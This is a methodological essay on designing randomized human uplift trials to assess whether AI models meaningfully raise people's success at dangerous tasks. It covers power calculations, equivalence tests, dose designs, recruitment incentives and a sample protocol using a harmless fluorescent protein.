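Gupta and colleagues put the burden of proof on showing that a model is dangerous, so a study too small to find a significant improvement counts in the model's favour. Requiring the improvement in both new and revised plans makes a real danger even easier to miss. If each comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement, and the two were independent, both would detect it only 64% of the time. Their minimum effect, a tenth of the grading scale, could serve as the threshold in a reversed test, which a model would pass only if the upper confidence limit for the improvement was below that threshold.

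The same logic applies to a model working alone. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treat the absence of a capability as a claim to test against a safety threshold. If the threshold is a 1% success rate, for example, a model must fail 299 independent attempts in a row before an assessor can be 95% confident that its rate is lower.

Small human trials are a poor basis for concluding that a risk is low. Romero-Severson and colleagues expect most laboratory studies to be too small for adequate statistical power. They recommend observing how participants use AI, which can reveal a danger. But if five people try a task with AI and all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 45%.

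### Sample sizes when success is rare

Suppose that 5% of people succeed without AI and 10% succeed with it. For 80% power at the 5% significance level, each group needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / 0.05² ≈ 430 people

The other sample sizes in this table come from the same kind of calculation, with 5% succeeding without AI and 80% power throughout:

| Purpose of the trial | People per group |
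|---|---|
| Detect a rise of 5 points | 430 |
| Detect it at the stricter level of p < 0.005 | 730 |
| Rule out a rise of 5 points when AI has no effect | 235 |
| Rule out a rise of 5 points when AI really adds 2 | 770 |
| Detect that the rise is 7.5 points in one half of the sample and 2.5 in the other | 1,720 |

Ruling out a 5-point rise takes far more participants if AI really adds 2 points than if it adds nothing, because the true effect is then only 3 points below the threshold. A trial planned on the assumption that AI has no effect will often fail to rule out a 5-point rise for a model whose small effect is acceptable.

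Existing trials are much smaller. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies. The 16 studies discussed in the interviews had a median of 110 participants. With 55 people in each group and a 5% success rate without AI, a trial has 80% power only if AI raises the success rate to about 23%.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends p < 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI, because early false positives could mislead a young field. This threshold is sensible for a company advertising a productivity gain, but in a safety decision, a stricter standard for finding uplift makes it easier to miss a real danger. The guidelines also suggest considering equivalence tests when researchers expect little or no effect, and these tests are better suited to safety decisions.

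Showing that one kind of user gains more than another, as in the last row of the table, takes thousands of participants. An assessor can often skip that comparison and recruit several hundred of the most worrying users instead, which is cheaper. A safety decision needs an upper limit on how much those users gain and doesn't require knowing how far they differ from everyone else.

### Outcomes that more people reach

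Studies need fewer participants if they measure intermediate outcomes instead of final success. If AI raises the share of people who get halfway through a project from 30% to 50%, about 90 people per group are enough to detect the increase. But the result is hard to convert into a limit on final success, because AI may also change how many of those who get halfway go on to finish.

Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend a segmented design, which helps with this by letting people attempt each stage even if they failed the one before. Suppose a procedure has three stages, and people without AI succeed at them 50%, 40% and 25% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives a 5% chance of completing the whole procedure. If AI raises the rates to 60%, 50% and 33%, the chance doubles to 10%, although no single stage improved by more than 10 points.

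Multiplying the success rates of the stages assumes that success at one stage is unrelated to success at another. People who are good at one stage tend to be good at the next, so true completion rates would probably be higher than this estimate. At least some participants should therefore attempt the whole procedure to check it.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that developers report the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The AI-alone score matters because people using a model can score lower than the model does by itself. In Merali's experiment with consultants, analysts and managers, the best models scored above 6 out of 7 on analytical tasks by themselves, but people using AI averaged about 4.3 whichever model they had. A determined user could have submitted the model's answer unchanged. On a written task, an assessor should therefore treat the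 higher of the AI-alone and combined scores as the model's potential.

### Assigning the strength of the model

Merali ran two experiments that used model strength as the dose, randomly assigning 13 language models of different strengths. For the first, Merali recruited 300 professional translators in 2024 to translate short texts from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each translated one text without AI to measure their skill, then five more with one of the models or, in the control group, without AI. Professional translators graded the work, and high grades earned a bonus.

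Access to any model cut the average time from about ten minutes to seven. Among people with AI, each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train their model was associated with 12.3% less time (p = 0.001) and grades that were 0.18 standard deviations higher. Random assignment makes the comparison between models fair, but it doesn't isolate the effect of computing power, because models trained with more of it also tend to be newer and to use better methods.

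Merali also split the translators by how quickly they had done the first text, which they translated without AI. Each tenfold increase in computing power reduced the time by 21.1% for the slower half and 4.9% for the faster half (p = 0.017). Splitting them this way is sound, but the fourfold gap is misleading. The regression estimates the reduction in seconds, and both percentages seem to be that reduction divided by roughly the same average time, although the published coefficients imply that the slower half took more than twice as long as the faster half. Relative to each half's own average time, the reductions would be roughly 15% and 9%. The p-value applies to the difference in seconds, so whether the percentages differ is still unknown.

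The 2025 experiment with over 500 professionals found a smaller and less certain gradient. Each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a 6.3% reduction in time taken, but the p-value is about 0.31 and the standard error implies an interval from 16% less time to 6% more. Merali's division of progress into 56% from computing power and 44% from better methods is very uncertain because it relies on this estimate.

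Merali describes separate trends for analytical tasks and for "agentic" ones, which required several steps with outside tools, such as making a project chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it, but the two trends don't clearly differ. For each year later that a model was released, task time fell by 10.7% on analytical tasks and 4.8% on agentic ones, a difference of less than one standard error. With Merali's full set of controls, the reductions are about 10% for both.

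There is better evidence that having any AI at all helped more with analytical tasks than with agentic ones. It raised earnings by $1.58 a minute on analytical tasks and $0.34 on agentic tasks (p = 0.043 for the difference). However, participants had a text-only chatbot with few tools, so the result is a poor guide to current agents. Earnings per minute is also a fragile measure, because a few very quick submissions can raise the average a lot. Before adjustment, AI raised base earnings per minute by about 50%, but average time fell by only 6%, and that fall was not statistically significant.

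Thirteen models are more than a risk assessment needs. If the models are evenly spaced and the gradient is a straight line, a trial with only the weakest and strongest models would estimate the slope as precisely as a thirteen-model trial, with about two fifths as many people. Adding a third model in the middle would raise that to about three fifths, but would let researchers check whether the gradient is curved.

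### Assigning training and use

Researchers can also randomly assign how much practice people get with AI. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training in using language models, so their trial can't show what 40 hours would have done. In a trial that varies training, the control group should spend the same number of hours learning to search scientific literature, or researchers may mistake the benefits of extra preparation for benefits of AI.

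A factorial design varies the model and the training together. If 400 people split evenly between AI and no AI, and between short and long training, each of the two main comparisons uses all 400. Suppose the success rates are as follows:

| | Short training | Long training |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10% | 12% |
| AI | 14% | 30% |

The average uplift is 11 points: 4 after short training and 18 after long training. If determined users will practise, the 18-point figure is the relevant one. Proving that training changes the uplift would take a much larger sample, but an assessor could instead give most participants the long training and calculate the upper limit of the uplift for that group.

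Researchers can study usage intensity by giving everyone AI and randomly encouraging half of them to use it more, for example with reminders or a bonus. They then compare the outcomes of everybody encouraged with those of everybody not encouraged, and divide the difference by the difference in use to get the average causal response. This design is cheap to organise but needs a large sample. If encouragement raises the share of people using AI from 50% to 70%, it changes behaviour for one person in five, so the trial needs 25 times as many people as one in which everybody follows their assignment. The control group should get equally frequent reminders about something else, in case reminders themselves make people work harder.

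Researchers could change the dose more forcefully with usage caps, randomly allowing participants 10 messages a day, 50 or an unlimited number, and then comparing everyone assigned to each cap. Participants may respond to a low cap by writing longer messages or saving messages for difficult moments, so the result measures the effect of the cap, not of each message. That is still useful to a developer considering usage limits, although a malicious user could get around them by opening several accounts.

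### Assigning tasks or people

In its trials with software developers, METR randomly chose which tasks would be done with AI, so each developer worked both with and without it. This removes stable differences between developers from the comparison. Suppose each developer does 15 tasks, and the times of any two tasks by the same developer have a correlation of 0.2. Assigning whole developers to AI or no AI would then need nearly five times as many tasks for the same precision.

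Assigning tasks works badly when people learn from the model, because they can carry the lesson into their next task without AI. It is also impossible for a project lasting weeks, or for a study of training. And developers can withhold the tasks they would hate to do by hand, as many did in METR's late-2025 trial. After that trial, METR listed six ways to continue studying productivity:

| Option | What it offers | Main weakness for risk assessment |
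|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive trials, perhaps at higher pay | More people may agree to work without AI | Too short to show learning |
| Observational data | Covers people who refuse trials | Heavy users differ from light users |
| Questionnaires | Cheap, and can ask about value | People misjudge their own gains |
| Fixed tasks | Nobody can withhold a task | People lack their usual knowledge of the work |
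| Evaluations of AI agents working alone | Easy to repeat for each new model | No human participants |
| Assigning developers to AI or no AI for all their tasks | Fewer reasons to withhold tasks | More people refuse, and the trial has less power |

The best design for risk assessment usually combines fixed tasks with random assignment of people. Fixed tasks are suitable because somebody assessing a particular danger already knows which task matters. They are a poor way to measure how AI changes an ordinary developer's job, because they can't show what people would choose to do with the tool. Higher pay and a short, intensive schedule would reduce refusals, though a study of practised users must allow time for practice. Observational data and questionnaires can show what kinds of people are missing from the trial.

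### Paying people to give up AI

If the people who refuse a trial gain most from AI, recruiting more volunteers won't correct the estimate. Researchers could instead ask each person for the smallest payment they would accept to work without AI for a month, and then draw a payment at random. If the random payment is at least as large as the amount the person named, they receive it and give up AI for the month. Otherwise they keep AI and receive nothing. Naming a higher amount can't increase the payment and could make the person miss one they would have accepted, so it is in their interest to answer honestly.

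The random draw also creates a randomized trial among people with similar prices. If draws range evenly from $0 to $2,500, someone who asks for $500 has an 80% chance of losing AI, and someone who asks for $2,000 has a 20% chance. Researchers can compare those who lost AI with those who kept it at each price, then weight the results by how common each price is. In this invented example, everyone has the same amount of work:

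| Price for a month without AI | Share of people | Time saved by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $500 | 40% | 10% |
| $500 to $1,500 | 40% | 25% |
| Over $1,500 | 20% | 50% |

A trial that offered everyone $500 would attract only the first group and find a saving of 10%. The weighted average is 24%.

Some people may ask for more than the largest possible draw. Researchers still won't know how much AI helps these people, but they will know how many there are. If they made up 5% of the population and the other 95% saved 24% on average, the overall saving would be between 23% and 28%, provided that AI doesn't slow that 5% down.

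The price people demand to work without AI reflects more than productivity. Somebody may demand a large sum because working without AI is tedious, or accept a small one because the employer gets most of the benefit. This doesn't bias the comparison at a given price. The payment might bias it by making people work harder, so researchers could give bonuses to randomly chosen people who keep AI and measure the effect.

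METR asked a hypothetical version of this question in its early-2026 survey, and suggests that a future survey should actually remove people's AI access for a month with some probability and also ask what employers would accept. A simpler check is to randomize the pay for joining a trial, for example by offering either $50 or $150 an hour, the rates in METR's two trials. Larger uplift among people recruited at the higher rate would be evidence that people who refuse to join gain more from AI.

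### Participants and control groups

Researchers can't recruit real attackers, so they have to use substitutes, usually novices. Trained biologists may gain more from AI assistance, however. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends piloting trials with experts now, because those trials will be harder to design. Researchers should also recruit practised AI users or train participants to that level. Prior skill and AI experience are the obvious effect modifiers to register, and researchers need to measure both before assigning anyone to a group.

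One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues distinguished how well people can use a model today from how well they could use it after a few more years of practice, two questions that researchers often confuse. A study of untrained participants can answer only the first, but a safety decision also depends on the second because a model may remain available for years.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends paying participants so that their motivation is similar to an attacker's. It also warns that people in the control group may use AI at home, talk to participants who have it, or see AI answers in a search engine. The experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggest restricting laptops, scheduling the two groups separately, and letting people admit to cheating afterwards without penalty.

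Cheating by the control group matters more in a test meant to show safety. If a fifth of the control group secretly uses AI and benefits as much as everybody else, a true uplift of 10 points looks like 8. Measured uplift also shrinks when people who are offered AI don't use it. In an ordinary trial, both problems make it harder to show a benefit, but in an equivalence-style test they make it easier for a model to pass. The model should therefore have to pass on both the intention-to-treat effect and the estimated effect of actually using AI.

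### Cost, ethics and speed

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* estimates that a well-powered uplift study costs millions of dollars, while developing a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands. Developers could therefore run benchmarks first and reserve trials for models that might be dangerous. A model that does badly on a relevant benchmark, despite serious attempts to elicit its abilities, is less likely to provide much help. GovAI considers a shortage of skilled staff a greater obstacle than money, and wants organisations to pool their efforts in dedicated teams.

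A trial must also avoid creating the danger it measures. Nobody can ethically ask participants to make a weapon, and even a written attack plan may be hazardous to store. Harmless procedures that need similar skills are safer, but the relevance of the results then depends on how similar those skills are. A trial usually covers only one route to the harmful outcome, and an expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues warned that finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule out uplift on others. Different organisations could test different routes and share trial designs.

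The hardest objection to answer is that companies can release several models in the time it takes to run one trial. The model being tested can also change during the trial. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that a model had started refusing more requests after an update, and that the earlier version was no longer available. Developers can prevent such changes by guaranteeing researchers access to a fixed version.

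Trial results inevitably go out of date. GovAI's post, which METR also published, proposes running a separate series of trials, ideally one every six months, instead of fitting each trial into a release schedule. Each new trial could include the strongest model from the previous one. If that model's uplift had changed, researchers would know that the participants or conditions had changed, and could allow for this when judging the newer model. An upper limit should also have an expiry date.

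### A protocol for a harmless task

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its current model could help people with some biology education do unfamiliar laboratory work. It could run a study that gives participants ten four-hour sessions to make a harmless fluorescent protein in ordinary laboratory bacteria and purify it. Participants would choose their own materials from a long list and get no human help. A pilot study would first adjust the difficulty until about 10% of people succeed without AI, and check that many more succeed when they can consult an expert.

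The main trial has 960 people, none of whom has used these methods before. Researchers randomly assign them to six groups:

| | 4 hours of training | 40 hours of training |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 120 | 240 |
| Previous model | 120 | 120 |
| Current model | 120 | 240 |

Participants with AI get training in using it, and the others get training in searching the scientific literature. Those who succeed receive a large bonus. The developer provides both models without the filters that block dangerous requests and doesn't change the models during the study. The staff who test the protein don't know which participants had AI.

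The main outcome is whether a participant has produced a set amount of pure protein by the end of the seventh session. In the last three sessions, anyone who got stuck receives working materials for the stages they didn't reach, so everyone provides data on every stage.

Before the trial, the researchers register two modifiers: hours of previous AI use and the score on a short practical test. They predict that people with more previous AI use will gain more, and they analyse both modifiers without cutoffs. The outcome for this analysis is the number of stages completed, because final success will be too rare. The researchers also compare uplift after 4 and 40 hours of training. For final success, this comparison has 80% power only if the two uplifts differ by about 13 points or more, so the trial could detect a large effect of training but could not rule out a moderate one.

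The decision depends on the people with 40 hours of training, comparing the 240 with the current model and the 240 without AI. The danger threshold is a rise of 10 percentage points. Everyone counts, including people who leave early. The developer removes extra safeguards only if the upper limit is below 10 points, both for the offer of AI and for its actual use. If everybody follows their assignment, those two estimates are the same, and the rule works like this:

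| Successes without AI | Successes with AI | Rise and 90% interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 of 240 | 31 of 240 | 2.9 points (−1.9 to 7.7) | Remove the extra safeguards |
| 24 of 240 | 41 of 240 | 7.1 points (2.0 to 12.2) | Keep them and recruit more people |
| 24 of 240 | 70 of 240 | 19.2 points (13.4 to 24.9) | Treat the model as above the threshold |

The upper end of a 90% interval is the one-sided 95% limit. If researchers intend to recruit more people after an unclear result, they must plan this in advance and use a slightly stricter limit, because each extra look at the data gives a dangerous model another chance to pass.

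If the data are analyzed only once, a model that has no effect would pass about 98% of the time, one that adds 3 points would pass 78% of the time, and one that adds 5 points would pass about half the time. A test strict enough to rarely clear a dangerous model would therefore sometimes lead the developer to keep safeguards on an acceptable one.

A pass applies to people like the participants and lasts for six months or until the developer releases a stronger model. At $25 an hour, wages for the main trial would be about $1.6 million, excluding bonuses, staff and laboratory costs.
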